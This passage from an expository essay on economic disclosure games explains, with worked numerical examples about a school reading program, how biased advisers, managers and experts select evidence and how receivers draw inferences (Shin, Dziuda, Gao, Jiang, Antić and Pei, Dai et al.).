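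If investors do not know θ, a good report raises their estimate of it. In Shin's numerical example, λ is 1, θ is either 0.05 or 0.1, and investors are risk-averse. They expect a return of about 2.9 percent up to the next report if they are sure θ is 0.05, and about 5.8 percent if sure it is 0.1. If they start from even odds, one new success raises the probability they assign to the higher θ to 0.66, while a report with no new success lowers it to 0.49. After good news, expected returns are therefore higher in the short run and lower later.

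Learning about θ could also explain why one positive earnings surprise tends to follow another. When a firm with a high θ issues a good report, investors raise their estimate of θ, but not all the way to its true value. The firm keeps beating expectations until their estimate reaches that value, even though investors use all the available information correctly at every step.

Shin does not test these explanations on data, and other theories explain the same patterns by assuming that investors react to news irrationally. He proposes testing his own by checking whether earnings are more volatile after a positive surprise than after a negative one, as his model predicts. He also compares his model with one in which volatility changes at random. In that model, very bad news raises expected returns, as very good news does, but in his, bad news lowers them in the short run. His account assumes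 that managers keep sanitizing while investors are unsure of θ, which he can guarantee only when the range of θ is small.

### Other equilibria and Shin's reply

The game has other equilibria even when investors know θ. Suppose there are again five projects, with r at 0.5 and θ at 0.6, and investors believe that a manager who shows only one or two successes has seen all his other projects fail. Managers with one or two successes then stay silent, while those with three or more show them all. After silence, investors know only that the manager has at most two successes, and they expect a total of 2.26. If he showed two, they would expect a total of only 2. Since nobody reports just one or two successes, investors never see evidence against their belief about such reports.

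Shin acknowledges the problem and refers to an appendix of his 2003 paper that constructs equilibria without sanitization. In these equilibria, the market treats certain disclosures as a bad sign, and every manager who can avoid making them does so. He replies that such examples show how hard it is to determine beliefs in these games, but that they do not make sanitization less simple or intuitive, especially for someone looking for hypotheses to test. He also grants that hiding every failure is a stark assumption that runs counter to conservative accounting, and he describes the strategy as a caricature of managers' discretion in presenting their case.

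Shin argues from plausibility, while Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016), in *Evidence Games*, give a general reason for choosing among equilibria. They assume that a sender who would do equally well by telling all or part of the truth tells all of it, and that every sender has a tiny chance of telling the whole truth regardless. Receivers then take an unexpected report at face value. In the five-project example, investors who unexpectedly saw a report of two successes would assume the manager had seen nothing else and expect a total of 3.5. A manager with two successes would therefore show them, so silence would no longer be an equilibrium.

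Hart and colleagues call the equilibria that pass this test truth-leaning, and say that the equilibria Shin selected lead to the same outcomes. They also prove that a receiver could do no better by committing in advance to a response for every report. Their example is a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. With probability 1/2, the professor has no evidence of his value and is worth 60 on average. With probability 1/4 he has good evidence that he is worth 90, and with probability 1/4 he has bad evidence that he is worth 30. A professor with bad evidence hides it, so the dean pays 50 to anyone who shows nothing.

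The dean could get professors to show bad evidence only by promising to pay them at least as much as if they showed nothing. Professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so paying them more would match the two groups' worth less closely than paying everyone 50. For the same reason, investors could not improve their estimates by promising a manager a good price for disclosing his failures.

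The agreement with Shin covers prices but not reports. With five projects and θ at 0.6, a manager who shows nothing gets an expected total of 1.43. If investors took an unexpected report of one failure and no successes to be complete, they would count the other four projects as still running and expect a total of 2. Some managers would therefore show a failure. Others who had seen four or five failures would copy them by showing only one, until investors valued that report no more than silence. A manager with no successes would still get 1.43, as in Shin's equilibrium, but some reports would contain failures.

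## Why a biased sender includes arguments against his own case

The manager in Shin's model shows his successes and hides every failure, and investors can allow for this because they know what he wants. A purchasing officer may be less sure whether her adviser earns a commission on each licence or is simply reporting what he found. Honest advisers usually have something unfavorable to report, so if she thinks he might be honest, a biased adviser has a reason to include something unfavorable too.

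Suppose the officer is choosing between the new reading program and the one her schools already use. The adviser has a list of points of comparison, such as price, test scores and training time, each favoring one program or the other. She knows that five points favor the new program. Between zero and five favor the old one, with each number equally likely, and only the adviser knows how many. The new program's quality is the share of all points that favor it. With probability 1/2 the adviser is honest and lists every point. Otherwise he is biased and wants her to buy the new program whatever its quality.

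If every biased adviser hid all the points against the new program, six in seven reports with five points for and none against would come from biased advisers, and the programs in these reports would have an average quality of 0.75. Only an honest adviser would report five points for and one against, so the officer would believe that report and estimate the quality at 5/6, or 0.83. A biased adviser with at least one point against the program would therefore do better to mention one. As more biased advisers do so, the gap between the two estimates narrows until both are 0.76. Mentioning two points against would lower the estimate to 5/7, or 0.71, so no biased adviser mentions two.

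### An expert who may be honest

Dziuda (2006), in *Strategic Argumentation*, analyzed the general version of this problem. A decision maker chooses between two alternatives, Left and Right, on the advice of an expert. The expert knows L arguments for Left and R arguments for Right. The total, N = L + R, varies from case to case, and the decision maker does not know it. The expert can show her any of the arguments, but he cannot invent one or prove that he has shown them all. Dziuda treats the numbers of arguments as continuous and scales them so that N lies between 0 and 1. An R of 0.5 therefore means that the number of arguments for Right is half the largest possible total.

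The quality of Right is R/(R + L). The decision maker chooses Right if her estimate of this quality reaches her threshold. The expert does not know the threshold, so a biased expert tries to make her estimate as high as possible. An honest expert shows everything. Dziuda also assumes that one more argument for Right raises its expected quality, other things being equal. This rules out cases like the one with ten projects, in which a second success lowered investors' estimate.

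*Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda 2011), the published version of a 2006 working paper, reports that in every equilibrium the biased expert sends messages containing arguments both for and against his preferred alternative. The arguments against it do not influence the decision maker, and the expert can persuade her only by showing enough arguments in its favor. The working paper has the same main results, along with the equations and extensions described below.

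A biased expert who wants Right shows all his arguments for it, because each one raises the decision maker's estimate. The number of arguments he shows for Left cannot affect her estimate up to a cutoff, λ_R. Dziuda proves this by ruling out the two alternatives.

Showing a few Left arguments instead of none cannot lower the receiver's estimate of Right's quality. If it did, no expert biased toward Right would show just a few, so she would infer that such a report came from an honest expert and believe it. If the report contained almost no Left arguments, she would put Right's quality close to 1. Her estimate after a wholly one-sided report would have to be even higher, but it is well below 1 because biased experts with Left arguments to hide also send that report.

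Suppose that her estimate rose with the number of Left arguments shown. A biased expert would then show as many as he could, and only an expert with no Left arguments would send a one-sided report. After seeing that report, she would put the quality at 1, the maximum, so no further argument could raise her estimate.

Her estimate must therefore be the same for any number of Left arguments from zero to λ_R. Above λ_R, only honest experts send the report, and she takes it at face value.

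### Finding the cutoff

At the cutoff, the estimate she forms by taking the report at face value must equal the average quality behind all reports up to that point. If the cutoff were lower, she would form a better estimate from a report just above it, and biased experts would switch to that report. If it were higher, her estimate would have to be one that no expert able to send the report could justify, because each has at least that many Left arguments.

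Let π be the probability that the expert is biased, and F(λ_R) the probability that L is no greater than λ_R, given R. The condition is

R / (R + λ_R) = [π × A + (1 − π) × F(λ_R) × B] / [π + (1 − π) × F(λ_R)],

where A is the average quality of Right among all experts with R arguments for it, and B is the average among those who also have no more than λ_R arguments for Left. All the biased experts count in the average, whatever their L, but the only honest experts who count are those with few Left arguments.

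Suppose that all combinations of L and R with a total of at most 1 are equally likely, that R is 0.5, and that the expert is biased with probability 1/2. Then L is uniform between 0 and 0.5, and F(λ) is 2λ. The average of 0.5/(0.5 + L) over this range is ln 2, so A is ln 2. Similarly, F(λ) × B is ln(1 + 2λ). The condition becomes

1 / (1 + 2λ) = [ln 2 + ln(1 + 2λ)] / (1 + 2λ),

so ln(1 + 2λ) = 1 − ln 2. The cutoff is about 0.18, and the decision maker's estimate after any report with no more Left arguments than this is 2/e, or about 0.74.

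Her estimate stays at 0.74 only if biased experts send these reports in the right proportions. For example, those with an L of up to 0.18 could show everything, while those with a higher L show fewer Left arguments the more they have. The table shows the result when R is 0.5.

| Left arguments shown | Quality if the report is complete | Quality if it is incomplete | Left arguments hidden if it is incomplete | Share of reports that are incomplete | Her estimate |
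|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 53% | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 49% | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 46% | 0.74 |
| 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 43% | 0.74 |

The table shows why she disregards the Left arguments even though each is genuine and relevant. Showing fewer of them makes Right look better if the report is complete. But if it is incomplete, showing fewer means the expert is hiding more, which makes Right look worse, and the two effects cancel out.

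### Who gains and who loses

The average quality behind a biased expert's report in this example is ln 2, or 0.69, so an estimate of 0.74 is 0.04 too high on average. Honest experts with few Left arguments also get 0.74, which is too low on average because the average quality behind their reports is 0.85. An honest expert with an L of 0.3 gets the correct estimate, 0.63, while a biased expert with the same arguments gets 0.74.

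These errors can change the decision. If the decision maker needs an estimate of 0.7 to choose Right, any biased expert with an R of 0.5 can persuade her, even if the true quality is only 0.5. If she needs 0.8, no expert with an R of 0.5 can persuade her, not even an honest one whose complete report shows a quality of 0.91. In this second error, which Dziuda calls a skeptic mistake, she chooses Left even though she and both kinds of expert would be better off if she chose Right.

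When the decision maker cannot rule out that the expert is biased, her estimate depends only on R, the number of arguments for Right. With the same even chance of bias, her estimate is 0.46 when R is 0.2 and 0.91 when R is 0.8. If she needs an estimate of at least 0.6 to choose Right, she will not choose it until R reaches about 0.33, however few Left arguments the expert reports. A short one-sided report therefore persuades few people, because the expert could easily be withholding many arguments for the other side.

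The more likely the expert is to be honest, the more a biased one can exaggerate. The next table keeps R at 0.5 and varies the chance of bias.

| Chance that the expert is biased | Most Left arguments a biased expert shows | Her estimate after his report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.70 |

The true quality behind a biased expert's report averages 0.69 in every row. A biased expert whom almost everyone trusts therefore gains 0.24 on average, and one whom almost everyone suspects gains almost nothing. The decision maker is still better off when bias is rare, since she meets fewer biased experts. In Dziuda's application to financial advisers, an adviser who secretly promotes a stock that few others promote will mention few arguments against it and will persuade more clients than an adviser promoting one that many promote.

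### When the bias may run either way

So far, the decision maker has known that a biased expert would want Right. But she may not know which option a biased expert would favor. A client may not know which investment fund pays her adviser the higher commission, and a reader comparing two drugs may not know which company paid for the research. The decision maker then cannot tell which arguments the expert would want to hide.

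In Dziuda's equilibrium for this case, the decision maker ignores short reports and can tell from long ones which way the expert may be biased. Suppose the expert is equally likely to be honest, biased toward Right or biased toward Left, and all combinations of L and R are again equally likely. If he shows fewer than about 0.23 arguments on each side, her estimate stays at 1/2. About three in ten reports are this short. Most come from biased experts who have too few arguments for their own side to send anything more persuasive.

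If he shows 0.5 arguments for Right and few for Left, she can rule out a bias toward Left, because an expert who wanted Left would never show so many arguments for Right. She then considers him equally likely to be honest or biased toward Right, so her estimate is again 0.74, as it was when a bias toward Left was impossible. A long report with similar numbers of arguments on both sides can come only from an honest expert, so she believes it completely.

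### Knowing the subject

The biased expert can hide Left arguments because the decision maker does not know N. In the working paper, Dziuda shows that the decision maker makes better decisions if her beliefs about N are less spread out, whatever her threshold and however likely the expert is to be biased. For the proof, Dziuda assumes that quality is uniformly distributed and independent of N, and that the distribution of N is symmetric around 1/2.

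Suppose the decision maker sees 0.25 arguments for Right. If the total number of arguments, N, could be anything up to 1, the quality of Right could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1. If she has made similar choices before and knows that N is between 0.45 and 0.55, the quality must be between 0.45 and 0.56, however many Left arguments the expert has hidden. If she knows N exactly, she can subtract the number of Right arguments, R, to find the number of Left arguments, L, and work out the exact quality.

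The same reasoning can make a less informed expert more useful. In another extension, the expert knows only some of the relevant arguments. Suppose that a stronger expert may know any amount from 0.2 to 1, while a weaker expert may know any amount from 0.2 to 0.4. Each shows 0.2 arguments for Right and none for Left. The share of the expert's arguments that favor Right could then be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent for the stronger expert, but only from 50 to 100 percent for the weaker one. The decision maker therefore knows more about what the weaker expert is hiding.

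She also has to consider how well each expert's arguments represent all the relevant ones. Dziuda measures an expert's quality by α, which is 1 for the best, and the loss of precision from having a weaker one by β, which runs from 0 to 1. If a share q of the expert's arguments favors Right, its expected quality is

1/2 + (q − 1/2) × (1 − (1 − α)β).

When β is 0, the weaker expert has fewer arguments but in the correct proportions, and nothing is lost. When β is 1 and α is 0.4, the expected quality of Right is only 0.7 even if all his arguments favor it. Dziuda suggests that β is low for an expert who has come across all the arguments and remembers some of them, and high for one who stops searching after finding a set number.

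Dziuda proves that a decision maker with a threshold of 1/2 should choose the weaker of any two experts if β is low enough. The more likely the experts are to be biased, the more precision she should give up. If she knew they were honest, she would have no reason to give up any, because an honest expert hides nothing. In Dziuda's example, a newspaper with many reporters gathers more material and so has more to select from. A small newspaper that prints only the most important news may find it harder to mislead readers, because they know roughly how much news to expect.

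### What the results depend on

The honest expert in the model shows everything, whatever the consequences. Dziuda also considers a benevolent expert, who wants the decision maker to choose well and may hide arguments if that would help her. He also ends up showing everything. If he has more Left arguments than the cutoff, a complete report gives her the correct estimate. If he has fewer, her estimate is too low, but no report he could make would raise it. But to prove that no other equilibrium exists, Dziuda still has to assume that a small fraction of experts report everything regardless. Some real senders may come close to this, since people in disclosure experiments sometimes hold back favorable evidence they know is misleading.

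Two accounts of what happens as honest experts become rare appear to conflict. According to *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the biased expert stops showing unfavorable evidence. In Dziuda's working paper, however, the cutoff rises as honest experts disappear, approaching 0.22 in the example.

The two accounts are compatible, because the cutoff is the most Left arguments a biased expert can show without lowering the estimate, and he does equally well by showing none. Some biased experts have to show a few, since otherwise reports with a few Left arguments would come only from honest experts and would lead to a higher estimate. With an even chance of bias and an R of 0.5, it is enough for about a fifth of biased experts to do so, provided they are the ones with the most to hide. If only 1 percent of experts are honest, about three in a thousand biased experts are enough.

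If concealing anything carries even a small penalty, a biased expert whose L is below the cutoff reports everything, because he has nothing to gain by hiding arguments. In the example with 1 percent honest experts, about 44 percent of biased experts with an R of 0.5 would do this. The decision maker's estimates are practically the same with or without the penalty, so the model's predictions about them are much more robust than its predictions about how often biased experts will mention unfavorable arguments.

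Unfavorable evidence can also appear when every sender is strategic. In *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, Jiang (2019) studied a hedge fund manager who has traded privately before opening the fund to investors. The investors do not know when he started, so he can leave out his earliest returns, but he cannot remove a bad week from the middle of the record. They judge the fund by the number of high returns minus the number of low ones. Suppose his weekly returns, from oldest to newest, were low, high, low, high and high. The last two weeks give a difference of two, and so do the last four, which include a low return.

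In Jiang's equilibrium, the manager shows at least the last four weeks. A manager who started only two weeks ago could not produce a four-week record, so a two-week record can come from more kinds of fund, and investors value it less. The manager may also include the first low return, which does not influence investors, just as Left arguments below the cutoff do not influence Dziuda's decision maker. Jiang uses the truth-leaning rule of Hart and colleagues, and its slight preference for honesty plays the same role as Dziuda's honest expert.

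A more restrictive assumption is that all arguments count equally. Dziuda's examples of two-sided messages include an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted the software cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well. Buyers would probably care about both points. But if arguments differed in importance, a biased expert could admit several trivial faults and hide a serious one. The cutoff limits how many arguments he shows against his case but does not indicate which ones.

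The result also depends on treating the number of arguments as continuous. Suppose the adviser has one point in favor of the new program and either no points or one against it, with equal probability. He is again biased with probability 1/2. If biased advisers hide the point against, a one-sided report leads to an estimate of 0.83. Admitting the point would reduce the estimate to 0.5, so they hide it. With five points in favor, one admission lowers the estimate much less, and a report with no points against is more suspicious. The claim that a biased expert always includes something unfavorable therefore applies when there are many small arguments, but can fail when there are only a few.

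Finally, the game has infinitely many equilibria. The cutoff equation applies to those in which a small change in the report changes the decision maker's estimate only slightly. In the others, her estimate stays the same over a range of values of R and then jumps. Dziuda sets these aside because they are less informative, require the decision maker to react very differently to nearly identical reports, and stop being equilibria if concealment has a small cost. The choice of equilibrium affects numbers such as 0.74 more than the main conclusions. In all the equilibria, the biased expert favors his own side but does not typically hide everything against it, and the decision maker relies only on the arguments for Right when she cannot tell whether he is honest.

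### Two-sided messages and real audiences

Studies in marketing usually find that two-sided messages are more persuasive than one-sided ones and make the speaker seem more truthful. The model only partly explains this, because both kinds of report from a biased expert lead listeners to the same estimate. Dziuda suggests that adding a few naive listeners, who take reports at face value, would explain the difference. These listeners give biased experts an extra reason to send one-sided reports, so the two kinds remain equally useful to the experts only if careful listeners find two-sided reports more convincing.

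Audiences often already know some of the arguments. Dziuda cites experiments in which two-sided messages worked better on people who initially disagreed with the speaker, and one-sided messages worked better on people who already agreed. People who had heard both sides were also harder to win over later with opposing arguments. Dziuda conjectures that the model would produce similar results if the decision maker already knew a few arguments at the start. Someone who knows an argument for Left expects an honest expert to mention it, and becomes suspicious if he does not. Dziuda acknowledges that the model does not explain why many politicians and media outlets have come to rely more on one-sided messages, and suggests competition or information overload as possible causes.

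## Which data a sender drops from a large dataset

Dziuda's biased expert includes unfavorable arguments to pass for an honest one. A sender with a large dataset may keep unfavorable observations even when the receiver is sure that he is biased. Even good reading programs fail some pupils, so thousands of results with no failures could not be complete. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, the sender therefore drops observations until the rest have the proportions that a better state would have produced. Gao (2024), in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*, illustrates this with clicks and purchases in a product trial. The example below uses the same proportions for the reading program.

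### Matching the proportions of a better program

Suppose the adviser's file now contains results for up to 10,000 individual pupils. Each pupil made no progress, some progress or strong progress. The program is equally likely to be good or bad, and the adviser and the officer both know what proportion of each result to expect from a good program and from a bad one.

| | No progress | Some progress | Strong progress | Total |
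|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good program | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| Bad program | 65% | 15% | 20% | 100% |
| File of an adviser with a bad program | 3,900 | 900 | 1,200 | 6,000 |
| Records he drops | 1,900 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Records he shows | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 4,000 |

With this many records, chance hardly affects the proportions, so the adviser can tell from his file which kind of program he is selling. Gao makes this exact by treating data as a continuous quantity, and shows that the results for finite datasets converge to the continuous results as the datasets grow.

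The adviser can remove records but cannot add any. Strong progress is 1.5 times as common with a good program, so he has too few records of it for the full dataset to be convincing. He keeps all 1,200, enough for a convincing report of 4,000 records. To get the other proportions right, he drops almost half of the records of pupils who made no progress and 100 records of those who made some.

In general, let f_k(d) be the share of outcome d in state k. A sender in state j who wants to imitate state k needs

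r_j(k) = the largest value of f_k(d) / f_j(d) over all outcomes d

times as much data as a sender who is really in state k. Gao calls this number the distinguishability factor. Here it is 3/2, so an adviser with a bad program can keep two thirds of his records.

Only the number of pupils who made strong progress affects the factor in this example, so the officer would learn just as much if she asked only for that number, or if the schools combined the other two results. The proportions exactly match those of a good program, so she could not use them to detect the missing records. As *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* points out, an observer needs some idea of how much data the sender should have.

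### How many records the officer requires

An adviser with a good program already has the right proportions, so he shows everything. The officer then sees the same proportions from both kinds of adviser, so only the number of records can help her tell them apart. Suppose she considers a file of 5,000 records most likely, with the probability falling steadily to zero at 0 and at 10,000. The third column of the table gives her belief that the program is good.

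| Records shown | Size of the file if the program is bad | Belief that the program is good | Belief if she expects larger files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 4,500 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 4,000 | 6,000 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 5,000 | 7,500 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 6,000 | 9,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 7,000 | impossible | 1 | 1 |

A report of 3,000 records in these proportions lowers her belief that the program is good from 0.5 to 0.31, although at face value it would leave practically no doubt that the program is good. An adviser with a bad program needs a file of 4,500 records to show 3,000, and she considers a file of that size 1.5 times as likely as one of 3,000. Report sizes within a range of 100 records also come from file sizes within a range of 150, which makes such reports another 1.5 times as likely. A report of 3,000 is therefore 2.25 times as likely to come from a bad program as from a good one.

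If the officer buys only when her belief that the program is good is at least 0.5, she requires about 4,600 records. Gao calls such a minimum the burden of proof. An adviser with a good program can meet it with a file of 4,600 records, while one with a bad program needs a file of about 6,900. The officer requires many records because an adviser who drops some has fewer left to show. Chance error, the usual reason to ask for more data, is negligible here.

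The standard hurts advisers who have a good program but little data. Only 22 percent of good programs come with more than 6,667 records, which is more than any adviser with a bad program could match. The receiver underrates the rest. On average, her belief that the program is good is 0.61 when it is good and 0.39 when it is bad. More generally, in Gao's equilibrium, a sender who discloses everything never does better than he would if the receiver knew the truth, and he often does worse.

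The result depends on how uncertain the officer is about the size of the file. If she knew that the file held between 4,500 and 5,500 records, an adviser with a bad program could show at most 3,667. Every adviser with a good program would show more, so she could always tell the two apart. Gao finds that the outcome approaches full information as uncertainty about the amount of data disappears.

The officer's beliefs also depend on which file sizes she expects. The last column of the table is for an officer who considers larger files more likely. Her odds that a file has 7,500 records rather than 5,000 are 1.5 times the first officer's. When she sees a report of 5,000 records, she thinks it more likely than the first officer does that a third of a larger file is missing, so her belief is 0.47 instead of 0.57.

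The same comparison explains Rappoport's result that a receiver is more skeptical of every report when she expects the sender to have more evidence. When a large publisher and a small charity show the officer the same 5,000 results, she should trust the publisher less if she thinks it has more data.

Showing more records does not always help an adviser. Suppose files cluster around 2,500 and 7,500 records, and no file holds exactly 5,000. If every adviser showed as many records as he could, a report of 5,000 records could come only from a bad program, and a report of 3,333 only from a good one. Advisers able to show 5,000 would then show fewer. In equilibrium, they choose a range of smaller numbers, so that any report of about 1,900 to 6,000 records leads to the same belief, 0.38. Some of them hold back even records of strong progress.

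### Middling programs and small files

If programs can only be good or bad, an adviser with a bad one always drops records, because the worst belief for him is certainty that his program is bad. If there are other kinds, some advisers with mediocre results disclose everything because they have too little data to imitate a better program convincingly.

Suppose a good program is worth 1, a bad one 0 and a middling one 0.5, and that middling programs are too rare to change the table noticeably. In Gao's example, the middle state produces the three results in proportions of 30, 47.5 and 22.5 percent. An adviser with a middling program needs 5/3 times as much data to imitate a good one. He runs short of records of pupils who made no progress, because a good program produces a larger share of them.

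If the adviser has more than about 7,700 records, he can show over 4,600 in the proportions of a good program. The officer's estimate is then above 0.5, so the adviser drops the rest. With fewer records, imitating a good program would bring an estimate below 0.5, so he shows everything. The officer believes this full disclosure completely if it contains at least about 2,200 records. Below that, some advisers with bad programs imitate him. They need 19/6 times as much data as he has, but imitating him benefits those who cannot reach 0.5 by imitating a good program. He still shows everything, but their imitation lowers the officer's estimate below 0.5.

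A worse program can even get a higher estimate from the same amount of data. With 9,000 records, an adviser with a bad program can show 6,000 in the proportions a good program would produce, and gets an estimate of 0.73. An adviser with a middling program can show only 5,400 in those proportions and gets 0.62.

The adviser with the bad program also has a reason to include exactly 3,000 pupils who made no progress in his report of 6,000. If he showed only 2,700, an adviser with a middling program and 9,000 records could have sent the same report, and the officer might suspect that it came from such an adviser. If he showed more than 3,000, an adviser with a good program and 6,000 records could not have sent it.

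*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* contains three general results for any finite number of states and outcomes:

- **Sufficiency.** Two experiments lead to the same estimates if they share the same states, the same prior beliefs about the state and the amount of data, and the same distinguishability factors. One may record three kinds of outcome and the other three thousand.
- **Existence and uniqueness.** There is an equilibrium in which every sender either discloses everything or imitates the complete data of a sender in a better state. It is unique except for random choices that affect nobody's payoff. The receiver's estimate never falls as a sender's amount of data rises, and it changes without jumps.
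- **Separation.** Take the burden of proof for any estimate v. Senders who fail it but would meet some easier standard have an average quality below v. Senders who meet it but would fail some stricter standard have an average quality of at least v.

The separation result can be checked against the first table of beliefs, where the estimate for 5,000 records is 0.57. If the officer lowered her standard from 5,000 records to 4,000, she would admit a group in which 48 percent of programs are good, while raising it to 6,000 would exclude a group in which 63 percent are good.

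### Announcing a response in advance

The officer bases her standard on her beliefs after seeing the report. Hart and colleagues prove that, under conditions Gao restates, she would gain nothing by announcing beforehand how she will respond to each report and keeping her word. Whatever the receiver believes, her expected payoff must have a single peak, rising up to her best action and falling beyond it. She must promise a single action for each report, not a lottery between actions. The sender must want the highest possible action whatever the truth, and must be able to disclose everything he has.

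As with the dean and his professors, an adviser with a bad program would reveal his whole file only if the officer promised to buy at least as much from him as she would if he imitated an adviser with a good program. She would prefer to buy less, so she would promise exactly that amount, and the promise would keep her from using what she learned.

The single peak matters because it means that, of two purchases on the same side of her ideal, she always prefers the closer one. Gao notes that other economists have found similar results when the receiver has only two actions and when there are several senders. The argument assumes the adviser's file is fixed, so it does not cover evidence he generates in response to her promise.

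Gao shows that her imitation equilibria are exactly the truth-leaning equilibria. A truth-leaning equilibrium is a limit of equilibria of altered games in which each sender gets a tiny bonus for disclosing everything and has a tiny chance of doing so regardless, as the bonus and the chance shrink to zero.

Without the truth-leaning rule, the hedge-fund game that Jiang studied has an equilibrium in which the manager never shows any returns, because investors would assume that a manager who showed any was hiding many bad weeks. The rule excludes this equilibrium by requiring investors to take an unexpected record at face value.

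### Leaving out only the oldest results

The adviser can drop any record, but Jiang's manager can leave out only the oldest weeks of his trading history. Investors cannot rule out earlier weeks with low returns, however long a history he shows.

Suppose a fund is equally likely to be a success or a failure. A successful fund has a good week with probability 0.6, and a failing one with probability 0.4. The manager's record is empty with probability 0.1. If it goes back at least n weeks, for any n of 1 or more, it goes back at least one more with probability 0.9. We write g for a good week and b for a bad one, with the oldest week first.

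The manager's payoff depends on the largest lead of good weeks over bad ones in any stretch ending in the present, with an empty stretch counting as zero. For the record (g, b), the last week alone gives −1 and both weeks together give 0, so the largest lead is 0. For (b, g, b), the last week gives −1, the last two give 0 and all three give −1, so the largest lead is again 0. Both managers therefore earn the same as one with no record.

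| Largest lead | Investors' belief that the fund is a success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.64 |

A successful fund has a largest lead of 0 with probability 0.27 and a failing one with probability 0.51, so the belief that a fund with this lead is successful is 0.34. A manager who has only just started should get 0.5, but he cannot prove that he has no earlier weeks. The full records (g, b) and (b, g, b) would also justify higher beliefs, of 0.5 and 0.4. A manager with only three bad weeks gains from being in the same group, because his full record would justify only 0.23.

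Some managers in this group show bad weeks that they could have left out. If they all showed an empty record, that record would lead investors to a belief of 0.34. Investors would take an unexpected report of one bad week at face value, which gives a belief of 0.4, so a manager with a single bad week would show it. Managers with longer and worse records would then also show just one bad week, until that report also led to a belief of only 0.34.

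The manager always shows at least the longest stretch that gives his largest lead. In the earlier five-week record, that stretch is the last four weeks.

### When each holder passes on a selection

Evidence often reaches a sender after other people have selected from it. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (Antić and Pei, 2026) studies a chain of people who each add one observation and pass on a selection. Its examples include parents who tell children stories about hard work and managers who tell new workers that effort pays.

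Suppose a different teacher runs the reading program each year. Each teacher sees one pupil's result and may also receive a folder of results from her predecessor. She decides how hard to work at the program, then chooses which results to pass on. Every teacher wants her successor to work hard, and the successor will work harder if she has a higher opinion of the program. The folder reaches the successor with probability δ (delta) and is otherwise lost. The successor cannot see when the last loss happened or in what order the results came.

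When δ is close to 1, teachers pass on only the most favorable kind of result. Antić and Pei prove this for equilibria in which every teacher strictly prefers her choice to any alternative and at least one of two conditions holds. The first is that replacing a result in the folder with a more favorable one always improves the successor's opinion. The second is that each teacher passes on every result above some cutoff and none below it.

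Suppose that teachers pass on strong and moderate progress and hide cases of no progress. The results since the last loss then consist of those in the folder and any hidden failures before, between and after them. A folder with four results has five gaps where failures may be hidden. A fifth result adds a success but also a sixth gap. Gaps contain more failures on average if the program is bad, so each additional gap is evidence against it.

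With the proportions from the first table, a result of some progress is 4/3 times as likely with a good program. Allowing for the extra gap, it multiplies the odds that the program is good by

4/3 × (1 − 0.65δ) / (1 − 0.5δ),

where 0.65 and 0.5 are the chances of no progress with a bad and a good program. If δ is 0.5, the result is 1.2, so a teacher gains by passing on a pupil who made some progress. If δ is 0.95, each gap hides an average of 1.6 failures with a bad program and 0.9 with a good one. The odds then change by a factor of 0.97, and she does better to leave that pupil out. The two effects are equal when δ is about 0.91. Above that level, teachers cannot keep passing on both kinds of result in equilibrium, but they can keep passing on strong progress alone.

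In Dye's model, a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses more of it. Here, teachers disclose fewer kinds of result when a folder is more likely to arrive. The models differ because disclosing the only possible item in Dye's model proves that nothing else is hidden, while adding one result to a folder suggests that there are more failures alongside it.

Successors can learn more even when teachers are more selective. Antić and Pei compare the most informative equilibria in which every teacher uses the same fixed cutoff. As δ rises, a teacher learns steadily more from her folder, even at the values of δ where her predecessors stop passing on one kind of result. Fewer results are lost, so more of the best ones accumulate, and this outweighs the narrower selection.

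These predictions conflict with the truth-leaning rule. When δ is high, a teacher who has received no folder and has seen one pupil make some progress passes on nothing. If her successor took an unexpected report of that pupil at face value, the teacher would pass it on, because the successor would think better of the program than after an empty folder. Gao's senders may therefore show moderate or unfavorable results that Antić and Pei's teachers would hide, partly because the two models assume different responses to unexpected evidence.

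Part of the result also holds without a chain. If a single sender holds an unknown number of results, and there is always the same high chance of one more, he shows only the best kind in any strict equilibrium with a cutoff. If the equilibrium instead meets the other condition, that better results always improve the receiver's opinion, he may sometimes show the second-best kind too. In a chain, this can't happen because each teacher can add only one result to what her predecessor chose to pass on.

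If strong progress is very rare and moderate progress is common, successors may learn more when teachers pass on only moderate progress than in the equilibrium where they pass on only the best results. Antić and Pei show that an equilibrium with only moderate progress exists for every δ, but it requires a successor to become more pessimistic when she unexpectedly sees a case of strong progress.

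## Senders who can run further tests in private

In most of the models so far, the adviser chooses from a file that already exists, but he could also add to it. If a first pilot goes fairly well, he can ask another school to try the program, and the officer will hear about that school only if the adviser likes the result.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) studied a sender who runs one test in public and can then run more in private. They had in mind drug companies, which register some clinical trials in advance but can run others after approval. Only the sender knows his capacity, which is the largest number of additional tests he can run.

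### What a lenient test can earn

At the start, neither party knows the true state. The sender announces the design of a test, and both see its result. He then learns his capacity, while the receiver knows only how likely each capacity is. He runs the private tests one at a time, designing each in light of the earlier results, and shows her any of them he likes. She sees both the design and the result of each test he shows. He cares only about her action, not the state.

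Dai and colleagues compare what the sender gets with his commitment payoff, which is what he would get if he could bind himself in advance to running one test and reporting its result. This benchmark comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's 2011 model of "Bayesian persuasion", in which the sender chooses the test but does not control what happens to the result.

In their main example, the receiver has three possible actions. Suppose the officer can equip no schools, two schools or three, and the adviser earns 1 for each school equipped. The officer equips none if her belief that the program is good is below 1/3, two if it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and three if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 she is indifferent, and for now she chooses the larger number. Her belief starts at 1/6, so without a test she equips no schools.

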